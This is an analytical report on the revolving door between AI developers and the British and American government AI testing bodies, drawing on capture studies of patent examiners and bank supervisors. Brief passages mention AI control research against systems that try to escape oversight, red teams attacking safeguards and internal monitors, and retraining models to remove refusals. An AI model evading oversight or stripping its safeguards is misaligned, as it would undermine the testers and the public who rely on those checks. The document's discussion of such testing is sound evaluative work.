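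The measure of performance is the weakest part of the study. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not obtain managers' ratings, so they asked staff how their boss would rate them. The average answer was high, at 6.1 out of 7, and the answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal evaluations that staff reported. The questions also asked whether staff completed their assigned duties, which a supervisor could do while being lenient with banks.

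The link between identification and performance also depends on statistical adjustment. The unadjusted correlation was only −0.05, and the larger figure appeared after adjustment for how strongly people identified with their profession and employer. The adjustment is reasonable, since people who feel attached to one group at work tend to feel attached to others, but it makes the result less secure than a simple difference between two groups would be.

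Veltrop and de Haan report that supervisors' identification with finance did not decline during their years at the agency. Their regression has a small positive coefficient (0.14), meaning that longer-serving supervisors identified with the industry slightly more. This is consistent with the relationship channel that Kwak described, in which regular contact draws officials toward an industry. It could also mean that supervisors who identified less with finance had left the agency.

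### From self-ratings to conduct

Veltrop and colleagues later addressed the worst of these problems in *Supervising Your In-Group?*, which combines an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch financial agencies and measures leniency. Supervisors who identified with the financial sector were more lenient. Past work in finance increased leniency indirectly, through this identification, and the effect was weaker among supervisors with a strong professional identity. The 2014 pattern therefore held for a much more relevant outcome. But researchers can't randomly assign people to banking careers, and those who chose one may already have differed from their colleagues.

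Researchers can use inspection records to study officials' behavior without surveying them. In *Mitigating ingroup bias in regulatory firms*, Park, Lee and Hahl (2025) followed 86 inspectors at a marine inspection company through 24,650 inspections of 462 vessels. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an outcome between two groups over the same period. Inspectors were less strict with clients who shared salient characteristics with them, but this bias was weaker among inspectors who had absorbed the norms of their profession.

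This is good evidence that safety inspectors can be more lenient with clients they feel an affinity for. It is only indirect evidence about hiring from industry, because the inspectors and these clients may have had something other than a former employer in common. The inspectors also worked for a private company, which needs to keep its clients.

Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) used share prices to study the appointment of executives at banking authorities, up to a third of whom had worked in finance or closely connected industries. Banks' market values responded more favorably when the appointee had such a background. The researchers attribute the difference to these executives' closeness to the banks, because superior financial expertise did not seem to explain it. Where former finance professionals sat on an authority's board, banks also grew faster and held less regulatory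 capital, which is meant to absorb their losses.

Investors had money at stake, so their expectation of leniency is some evidence, but they formed it before any leniency happened. The figures on growth and capital don't establish that appointing a banker caused the leniency, because a government that wants lighter supervision may appoint a banker to provide it. The government's policy would then explain both the appointment and the leniency.

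Cohen (1986), an older study that Veltrop and de Haan cite, found that Federal Communications Commission commissioners with industry experience supported industry interests more than other commissioners did in decisions between 1955 and 1974. The study has the same difficulty, because presidents choose the commissioners and may well have chosen those with industry experience for their views.

### Past jobs and hoped-for jobs

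In surveys of attitudes, the choice of which attitude to measure matters a good deal. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) found three distinct forms of capture among Australian nursing-home inspectors: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with the problems homes face in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement. An inspector could show one form without the others.

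Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Inspectors' hopes of getting an industry job predicted identification with the industry and sympathy for it, but their past jobs did not.

This seems to conflict with the Dutch results, in which past jobs did predict identification. The difference may come from the industries themselves. Ambition may also explain part of the Dutch finding, because Veltrop and de Haan asked supervisors how long they had worked in finance but did not measure whether they hoped to return. If former bankers are more likely than their colleagues to want another banking job, a survey that covers only past work will make an effect of their plans look like an effect of their old career.

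The Australian finding also undermines the division between economic and cultural capture. Identifying with an industry seems cultural, but the people who did so were those with something to gain from it. Kwak expected the two kinds of capture to reinforce each other. However, Makkai and Braithwaite measured attitudes, and an inspector who sympathizes with a nursing home may still report its violations.

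### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence that the prospect of a job changes decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and the examiners to the law firms that some of them joined. These firms file applications for inventors and like to hire people who have worked at the office. According to Boult, a law firm that summarized the study, it covered more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom left for law firms.

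Patent examination is unusually well suited to this kind of research. The office sorts applications by technology and distributes them more or less at random among the examiners in a specialist group, so an examiner cannot easily pick out strong applications from a favored firm. The firm's name and address appear on the cover sheet of each letter, so the examiner knows who the applicant is. Supervisors are supposed to review decisions but usually approve them with little scrutiny, which leaves even junior examiners with a lot of discretion.

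Higher pay in private practice is also a temptation. After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, including incentive pay. A former examiner with a law degree can start in private practice at as much as $160,000.

Patent examiners who later joined a law firm had granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to that firm. At that rate, an examiner who normally grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 of every 100 from the future employer. The estimate held when Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for how lenient each examiner was overall and how successful each firm was overall, so it is not explained by lenient examiners leaving or successful firms hiring alone.

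The link between an examiner's leniency toward a firm and a later job there could still have an innocent explanation. The firm might get to know an examiner who happened to like its applications, and offer them a job because they got along. The leniency would then have led to the job, even though the examiner didn't have a job in mind.

To answer this, Tabakovic and Wollmann reasoned that examiners rarely know which firm will have an opening but often know where they would like to live, so they should also favor firms near the one they eventually joined. Grant rates were in fact 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code. The favoritism was also strongest in years when private employers were hiring and weaker in recessions, whereas a friendship between an examiner and a law firm should not depend on the national job market.

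One test uses the location of examiners' universities. People often move back to where they studied, and the location of an examiner's university helped predict where a law firm would later hire them. Examiners who left for law firms had granted more patents to firms near their old university. They had graduated before deciding any applications, so their decisions could not have caused this connection. Loyalty to a college town does not seem to explain it either, because examiners who stayed at the patent office did not show the same pattern.

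Favored firms also got worse patents, judging by citations, which are a rough measure of quality. Later inventors cited a patent 21 to 27 percent less often if its examiner had gone on to work for the firm that filed it, as one would expect if examiners had applied a lower standard. Tabakovic and Wollmann report in their appendix that examiners struck out 1.42 fewer claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers) from applications by future employers. Some of their estimates for claims shrink when they limit the influence of extreme values, so the claims results deserve less weight than the grant rates.

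Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern in the data as a corrupt bargain. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a tacit understanding can be enough. A bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. When the reward is a job, officials and firms need only look at how earlier officials behaved and what happened to them afterwards. An investigator will therefore probably not find written evidence of a deal.

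### Currying favor and displaying skill

An official who wants an industry job can go easy on possible employers in the hope of gratitude, or be tough and show how well they understand the rules. A company in trouble with an agency has little use for a former official who was bad at the job. If firms mainly pay for skill, the revolving door could make regulators stricter.

The two accounts make different predictions. If officials curry favor, they should be softest on the firms most likely to hire them, especially while those firms are hiring. If officials display skill, the tougher ones should get better jobs, and no particular firm should get special treatment.

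The patent results fit the first prediction very well. Some of the evidence for the second comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets and many of whose staff move into private practice. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, cites a count of 789 notices over five years in which former SEC staff disclosed that they planned to represent outside companies before the commission. More than half came from former enforcement division staff. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied the careers of SEC lawyers and, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, found that the law firms that defend companies against the SEC hire the harsher prosecutors.

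Tabakovic and Wollmann also place Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), who studied American bank regulators, among researchers who compared states or periods and tended not to find capture. Related work shows how much bank supervisors' strictness can vary for other reasons. In *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, Seru describes a legal arrangement under which federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The bank and the rules were the same, so Seru attributes the gap to the agencies' different designs and incentives. This suggests that officials' leniency can depend on who they answer to as well as where they hope to work.

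Firms' hiring decisions are harder to interpret. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appoint between 10.3 and 28.9 percent more former regulators after a one-standard-deviation increase in the regulation that applies to them. A firm facing stricter rules needs people who understand them, which supports the skill account. But that is also when a firm most needs connections at the agency, so the result does little to show whether firms hire former regulators for their skill or their connections.

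The patent and SEC results appear to conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Suppose the average official rejects 40% of applications, while an ambitious colleague rejects 50% in general but only 42% of those from a firm the colleague hopes to join. A researcher who compares officials with each other will find that the ambitious one is tough and, if the firm then hires that official, will conclude that toughness helps officials get hired. Another who compares the same official's decisions across firms will find favoritism. Both findings are correct, because the favored firm faces a tougher official than average but still gets an advantage over its competitors.

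The SEC result is of the first kind. It concerns how harsh lawyers were in general, and Tabakovic and Wollmann note that it is not specific to particular defendants. A harsh prosecutor could still have made an exception for a future employer's clients.

Credit analysts, who rate how likely companies are to repay their debts, seem to show both kinds of behavior at once. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Kempf (2015) found roughly the same in another group of analysts, but also that they were more accurate overall. They worked for private rating agencies, so the comparison with government is loose. Still, an employer that hires the best analysts could easily end up with people who were unusually good at their jobs and had also rated it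 a little too generously.

Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that even if the prospect of a job biases examiners, it may also make them work much harder. Their data do not show whether the public would be better off if examiners had no such prospect.

### What carries over to AI institutes

The incentive to curry favor with future employers readily applies to AI testers. Among patent examiners, visible favoritism can accompany a pay rise of perhaps $60,000 or $80,000, so the multimillion-dollar offers that AI testers receive ought to be a stronger temptation, though many at the British institute have turned them down. Only the examiners who later left favored firms near their old universities. Testers who intend to stay in government may be similarly unaffected, but outsiders can identify them only in hindsight.

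The statistical methods used in these studies would not work for the AI safety bodies because the samples are too small. Suppose that a tester gave favorable results 60 percent of the time in general and 69 percent of the time to a future employer, an effect about as large as the one at the patent office. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need roughly 440 results of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By spring 2026 the British institute had tested a little over 30 models in total. Surveys have the same problem. Detecting a correlation as weak as 0.17 takes about 270 people, and the American center has around thirty. A researcher could therefore find no effect at either body even if its testers were as biased as the patent examiners.

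There are also few companies to compare. Patent examiners deal with many law firms in many cities, most of which they will never want to join. An AI tester deals with a handful of frontier developers and might be glad to work for any of them. If the tester went equally easy on them all, comparing their results would not reveal the leniency. Chinese models offer a partial comparison, since few British or American testers can expect to work for their developers. But the British and American governments have their own reasons to be hard on Chinese models, so a stricter report on one would be difficult to interpret.

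Leniency would also take a different form at the British and American institutes. A patent examiner grants or refuses an application, and a bank supervisor can lower a rating. The institutes issue no licenses or fines, so they could be lenient only through softer tests or milder reports, which are harder to count than patents. Teams also usually produce these tests and reports, which gives one ambitious person less room to influence the result than an examiner has with an application that a busy supervisor barely reads.

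The skill account may fit AI testers better than it fits patent examiners. Developers hire people to attack their models before criminals do, and a tester who has broken a rival's safeguards in six hours has shown the skill they want. An ambitious tester therefore has a strong reason to find as many such faults as possible, but much less reason to pursue questions that developers would not pay to have answered, such as whether a company should have trained a model at all. These career incentives could lead an institute to test some risks rigorously and neglect others, and its rigorous work would make it look independent of developers.

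Professional identity protected supervisors in the Dutch surveys, but it is less certain to protect government AI testers. Veltrop and de Haan treated supervisors and the financial sector as rival groups. Bank supervision is an established occupation with its own agencies, clearly distinct from banking. AI testing is only a few years old, and many of those who do it work for developers. A government tester who identifies strongly with the profession may be identifying with colleagues inside the companies, which could add to the bias.

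Money and careful recruitment may also help. Veltrop and de Haan cite Berry (1979), who found that American state utility commissions with larger budgets and stricter recruitment were less susceptible to capture. The British institute has a far larger budget than the American center.

Some people who move from a developer to a government institute may have left because they thought the company was behaving recklessly. A question about years in the industry would not distinguish them from contented colleagues who wanted a change. Any bias they have may run against their former employer, even if they still share its beliefs about what AI can do and which dangers matter. In the Dutch survey, years in finance accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in how strongly supervisors identified with the industry, which suggests that career history predicts little about any one person. In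 a body of thirty people, a few dissenters of this kind could easily outweigh the average tendency.

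## Who has worked for whom

The table below covers thirteen people who have led the British institute, the American center or an important part of their work since 2023. Four had worked for a frontier developer before they joined, and two have since taken a role at one. The table leaves out stand-ins such as Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, who became the American center's acting head in July 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

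| Person | Senior post | Developer job before | Developer role since |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British institute** | | | |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, since 2023 | None known (early investor in Anthropic) | None known |
| Oliver Ilott | Director, 2023–25 | None known | None known |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–26 | None known | None known |
| Henry de Zoete | Director, since August 2026 | None known | None known |
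| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, since August 2026 | None known | None known |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, 2023–26, now vice-chair | OpenAI | None known |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, 2024–26 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None known |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Unclear | None known |
| Yarin Gal | Former research director | None known | None known |
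| **American center** | | | |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, 2024–25 | None known | Anthropic, since 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, now senior technical adviser | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation board, since September 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Chosen as director, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | None known |
| Chris Fall | Director, April–July 2026 | None known | None known |

All four people with a developer background had worked for OpenAI. Seven of the thirteen have left, and of those, only Kelly is known to have gone to a developer. Christiano took his seat at OpenAI while keeping a government post. Both counts could be too low, since they include only jobs that a company, a government or the press has made public.

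Developer backgrounds are more common among the technical leads than among the directors. Of the six people chosen to direct either body, only Burns came from a developer, and he held the post for only days. At least three of the five people who led technical work (Leung, Irving, Summerfield, Gal and Christiano) came from developers. If industry backgrounds have skewed anything, they are therefore more likely to have skewed technical judgments about models than decisions about the bodies' purpose, which directors and ministers mostly make. Leung is an exception among the technical leads because she also advised the prime minister on AI for about a year.

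### The British record

Hogarth's tie to the industry was financial. He backed Anthropic early and, according to The Star, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined the institute. He called the sale "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion, or 225 times as much. An early stake would have grown by less than that if later investors diluted it.

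Selling shares is a good remedy for economic capture, because the seller no longer gains when the company does, but it does much less about cultural capture. Hogarth invested in Anthropic before most investors had heard of it, so he presumably thought well of the people who ran it, and may still. His regard for the industry had limits, though, since he had publicly warned against a race to build stronger AI.

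The institute's three directors all came from inside government. Ilott had worked on Brexit and the pandemic before becoming a senior official in the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He left the institute for a more senior government post in 2025 and has led the government's new AI Taskforce since August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Beaumont, who replaced him, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that he had held government posts since 2007. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

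De Zoete, who took over from Beaumont, is harder to classify. As Sunak's AI adviser, he led the work to set up the institute. He is also a company founder and, by his own account, an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups". Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reported that in March 2026 the department gave him a part-time job attracting investment to Britain, which involved meeting investors and business leaders. Five months later he became head of the institute, which tests some of the companies a government would most like to attract. The department said his March appointment followed the recruitment rules, but did not disclose his hours or salary, or whether it had advertised the post.

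Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, has been with the institute from the start, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. It lists him as head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce and later as manager of the institute's research and testing teams. UKTN, however, presented him as someone joining the institute.

Of the technical leaders, Leung moved most directly from a developer. Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) reports that she left OpenAI, where she had led work on governance, in 2023 to become the institute's chief technology officer. She had also worked outside industry. Before joining OpenAI, she co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and BusinessCloud reports that she was its head of research and partnerships until 2020. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security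 Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She remains vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

The table lists Summerfield as "unclear" because the AI Security Institute describes him and Irving together, as having "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Irving worked at both companies, so Summerfield may have led teams only at Oxford. If Summerfield had also worked for DeepMind, the count would be five out of thirteen.

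### The American record

Kelly came to the American institute from the Biden White House, where she was an economic policy adviser. When she got the job, TIME reported that she had been involved in Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. As director, she oversaw the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left on February 5, 2025, sixteen days after President Trump took office.

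Kelly joined Anthropic in March, according to the Daily Beast, about a month after she stopped running the body that tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic confirms the job, though not the month, in an announcement about its work in Rwanda that quotes her as its Head of Beneficial Deployments. Her biography in Fortune (2025) gives the same title.

Kelly's move to Anthropic looks like that of the patent examiners who joined law firms whose applications they had decided, but there are explanations other than favoritism. A political appointee whose president has just left office needs a new job anyway. Anthropic also hired others from the Biden White House, including Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI, which suggests it wanted that kind of experience whether or not someone had dealt with its models. And Kelly's team works with governments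 and nonprofits on uses such as education and health, which are not closely related to safety testing. Evidence of favoritism would have to come from the institute's decisions under her, for example if it had given Anthropic easier terms than OpenAI.

Christiano's ties to developers are closer and more complicated. He led alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was also involved with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body for Anthropic, and left it when he joined the American institute in 2024 (Financial News, *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director*, 2026).

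In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was public, the technology site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it. The site relied on unnamed sources, who said that the decision came from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and that the agency had rushed the hiring. Staff mainly feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about human extinction. Raimondo announced the appointment the following month.

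The complaint came from a few anonymous sources, so it is unclear how many people at NIST shared it. Still, it was close to a charge of cultural capture, by a movement rather than an industry. The movement and the industry are hard to separate, because effective altruists helped found and staff some of the AI companies. Financial News reports that in the mid-2010s Christiano lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and that both were involved in the movement. Someone with that background might be unusually strict about the risk of losing control of AI and pay less attention to, say, discrimination by hiring software. Developers would welcome less attention to discrimination, but probably not the strictness about losing control.

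In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. According to the foundation, he also sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains a senior technical adviser at the American center, where he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) wrongly put him on both boards, and Financial News wrongly reported that he had left the American center.

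In 2024, Christiano gave up his role overseeing one developer when he joined the government. Two years later, he took on a similar role at another developer and kept his government post. His recusal is broad, so the center, which has about thirty people, can no longer use one of its best-known experts for model evaluation, which is its main technical job. The recusal also covers only future work. Christiano already knows how the center tests models, including those of OpenAI's competitors, and he will still have that knowledge when he attends committee meetings at OpenAI.

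Christiano's public views have not softened. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. By mid-November, he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He said of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

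This is decent evidence against the idea that OpenAI bought his silence. It is weaker evidence about his years as a tester, since a person can be alarmed about the industry and still trust former colleagues on a particular result. OpenAI also gains from having a critic on its board. It called him "an independent voice" in its announcement, and readers may think better of the company for appointing one.

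Burns would have been the most direct transfer from a developer to the top of a testing body. He had most recently worked at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, while Mitchell wrote that he was still going through the hiring process. Either way, he had no time to influence anything, and his Anthropic background seems to have counted against him because the administration was in a dispute with the company. His replacement, Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported Fall's departure in July.

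### Advisers and ministers

Critics often mention better-known people who never worked for either body. Sunak, who created the British institute, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs external affairs at Anthropic. An official committee barred both men from lobbying for two years, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. In the United States, Dean Ball helped draft President Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser and joined OpenAI in July 2026, Financial News reports.

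Matt Clifford caused the biggest row. He advised the British prime minister on AI until the end of July 2025, and Leung took over the role in August. Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. In 2026 Anthropic gave him what Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described as a global lobbying role, and he intended to stay on at ARIA. Onwurah told the AI minister in a letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that this "creates a clear conflict of interest". Clifford stepped down from ARIA three days later, according to Financial News. Onwurah had also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to solve. That question applies equally to Christiano, whose appointment followed within the week.

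These moves are relevant to the economic theory of capture, which applies more directly to the politicians who fund and direct the testers. A minister who hoped to work for a developer could help the industry by delaying a law or leaving the institute without powers, even if its staff carried out every test honestly. None of these men carried out the institutes' tests, so their moves are not evidence about the tests.

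But a job someone takes after losing office is poor evidence of what they wanted while they held it. When Sunak said in 2023 that he would not "rush to regulate", Anthropic was a tiny fraction of its present size. City AM argues that the companies are paying for knowledge of how government works as well as access to it. That would make former insiders attractive even if they had never done the company a favor.

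Outside organizations have also placed people in the institute's former parent department. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and Faculty, a British technology firm, all sent senior staff there. In one case the Blair institute hired the official in charge of the government's AI program, then lent the same person back to do the same job. None of the three is a frontier developer, and these people worked in the department rather than at the institute. The arrangement could still affect the institute indirectly, through the officials who set policy around it.

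### Irving's account of his own outlook

People's job histories reveal very little about what they came to believe in those jobs. Irving is unusual in having written about this twice, after he joined the British institute and when he was about to leave.

Irving's earlier essay, *Why I joined AISI*, shows that he already had doubts about working for a developer. He wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. He added that safety research inside a company also speeds up AI progress in general. He thought the arguments for doing that research anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

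In his leaving essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that when he left DeepMind in 2023 to advise on policy, he assumed he was giving up technical safety research, because most of the research he cared about seemed to belong inside developers, with their large models and full access. He now calls this a "bad take", formed with his "AI lab blinders on". He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. But he says people there easily come to think that this is the research that matters, and their shared tastes and "a dose of groupthink" then keep companies' safety teams to a fairly narrow range of strategies.

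This comes close to a first-hand description of cognitive capture. He had sincerely seen the field as his colleagues at the company did, although he was critical of the company's incentives. He took that view with him into government and lost it there. The Dutch financial supervisors, by contrast, did not identify less with the industry the longer they worked as supervisors. Public service may undo an industry outlook in some people, though perhaps only in those who were already uneasy about the industry when they left.

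There are reasons not to rely too heavily on his account. He is leaving to found a nonprofit that will do alignment research outside the companies, so he has an interest in concluding that such research is valuable. Both essays are also recruitment pitches for the institute, which he will continue to advise. He changed his mind about where people should do research, which is very different from changing his estimate of how dangerous a particular model is. There is also a selection problem, since a colleague who still had the blinders on would not know it and so would not write such an essay.

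One detail suggests that Irving's background did not confine the institute to the developers' agenda. When the institute began research on AI control (ways to limit the damage from a system that tries to escape human oversight), no developer had such defenses in place, so his team had to simulate them before it could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind, though Irving does not claim that the institute's work was the reason.

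### Why the institutes hire from developers

Suppose a developer offers $2 million a year to someone earning the British institute's usual maximum of £145,000 (about $195,000). Two years at the institute would cost that person about $3.6 million before tax. Many of the institute's staff have given up pay on roughly this scale, so it is hard to believe they care mainly about money.

The institute could not close the pay gap with developers even if the rules allowed it. Its budget is £66 million a year. Employing 100 technical staff at £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, but at $2 million each they would cost roughly £150 million, more than twice that budget. The institute could probably afford to pay a few key people much more, but it will never outbid a developer for a whole team. It has to recruit people who want something other than the highest salary, many of whom worry about AI. Some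 will have left a developer because of that worry.

For ordinary testing jobs, the institute can find people who have never worked for a developer. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads its red team, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Senior research posts are harder to fill this way because few people outside the largest companies have directed research on the most capable models. Irving ended the essay he wrote on leaving by inviting experienced research directors to replace him.

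The case for hiring from developers is therefore strongest for a few senior technical posts. Industry assumptions could also do the most harm in those posts, because a chief scientist influences what dozens of people study, while a junior tester affects only a few experiments. Pairing the former company researcher with someone from a university or an intelligence agency should help, as long as that second person has the knowledge and standing to disagree. The British institute has had such a mix at the top, but the American center is much smaller and has depended more on Christiano.

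The prospect of leaving for a developer may be a bigger risk than having come from one. Some of the British staff call their work a "tour of duty", which implies a temporary stay. American patent examiners who later left for law firms showed favoritism. The small record at the AI bodies fits this concern in one respect, because Kelly, the only person in the table known to have left for a developer, had never worked for one before. A ban on hiring from developers would have kept out Leung, Irving, Christiano and Burns, but it would not have prevented Kelly's move.

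### What the record leaves out

The table covers senior leaders, but most of the people who run the tests are more junior. The British institute says its technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but doesn't give the number from each. How many of the hundred or so came from developers would matter more than anything in the table, especially if they test their former employers' models.

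Thirteen careers are also too few for percentages to mean much. One of the seven people who left is known to have gone to a developer, and one more would have doubled the rate. The rate is also hard to judge without an obvious standard for comparison. Officials with technical skills have always left government for better pay, and one in seven might be low for people this much in demand.

A career record can show that someone had the opportunity, and perhaps a motive, to favor a company. Showing influence would also require evidence about decisions, including who worked on which test, what they found, and whether a colleague with a different background would have reported it differently. No evidence has emerged so far that Kelly's move or Christiano's led to a decision in favor of OpenAI or Anthropic.

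The record also doesn't show where people hope to work. Among the Australian nursing-home inspectors, wanting a job in the industry predicted sympathy for it, but having worked in it did not. If a tester goes easy on OpenAI in the hope of a job offer that never comes, their career history will show no connection to the company.

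## Access agreements, test results and company money

Testers need a developer's permission to do their work, even if they have never wanted a job there. The terms of that permission limit what they can find, and fear of losing it could affect what they publish.

### What a tester needs from a developer

Testers need the version of the model that the public will use. Developers adjust their models up to the day of release and beyond, and a small change can override a safety feature. *Safety first?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) warned that this left the UK AI Safety Institute open to a "bait-and-switch", in which it tests one version and the public gets another. A company in a hurry can do this unintentionally by changing the model after the testers have finished.

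Testers also need time and computing power. When the British institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos on simulated cyberattacks, it let each attempt run to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was still improving at that limit. A tester that had to stop at 10 million tokens would have understated the model's abilities, even if it had no wish to please Anthropic.

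Testers assess how well a model's safeguards work by attacking the version the public will get. They also need a copy with those safeguards reduced or removed to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them, because refusals hide its capabilities. Some questions require information from inside the company, such as what data it used in training. Testers also need to be free to publish what they find.

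*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defense think tank RUSI, sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the lowest level, testers can only put questions to the model, read its answers and see basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible words, and lets testers retrain it on new material. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

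If a model refuses a hundred requests for help with a nerve agent, a black-box tester knows only that it refused. A tester with grey-box access could check whether a little retraining removes the refusals, which is what a determined criminal would try with a stolen copy. Only a white-box tester could search the training data for useful information about nerve agents.

Hurel and colleagues wrote only about private evaluators, so their levels fit the government institutes only roughly. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that Britain's AISI could usually do no more than send prompts through a programming interface, which is black-box access. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were also giving AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. By July 2026, AISI staff were attacking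 the monitoring systems that companies use internally. Yet in May 2026, developers still gave AISI no information about how they had trained their top models. AISI therefore knows much more about the defenses around a model than about how the model was trained.

No common minimum exists for outside evaluators' access to models. Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that some companies are fairly open with these evaluators while others allow almost no access to unreleased models. Their report draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, some of them from developers, and Google supported the project. As one would expect, the group took the companies' security worries seriously, and it listed seven ways access could go wrong, including theft of the model and stolen passwords.

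Developers have reason to worry about security when they share models with outsiders. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But a company can also cite security as a respectable reason to refuse a tester whose findings it dislikes. An outsider who hears only that a developer declined "for security reasons" cannot tell which motive mattered.

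### The voluntary agreements

The British arrangement began at the Bletchley Park summit, where companies promised to let the new institute test their frontier models before deployment. The government welcomed these commitments in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that carries parliamentary records. The Ada Lovelace Institute names the companies as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

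Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access that Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had asked for. MPs on the Commons science committee asked the government to list the models that AISI had been unable to access and to name any company that had refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The MPs relied on reports by Politico, and the Ada Lovelace Institute also cited press reports, so the two accounts are probably not independent. AISI did get some access, since it announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. The responsible department did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether it had tested every model the companies had promised.

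The American agreements were more formal. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute, covering access to major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to advise both companies on safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

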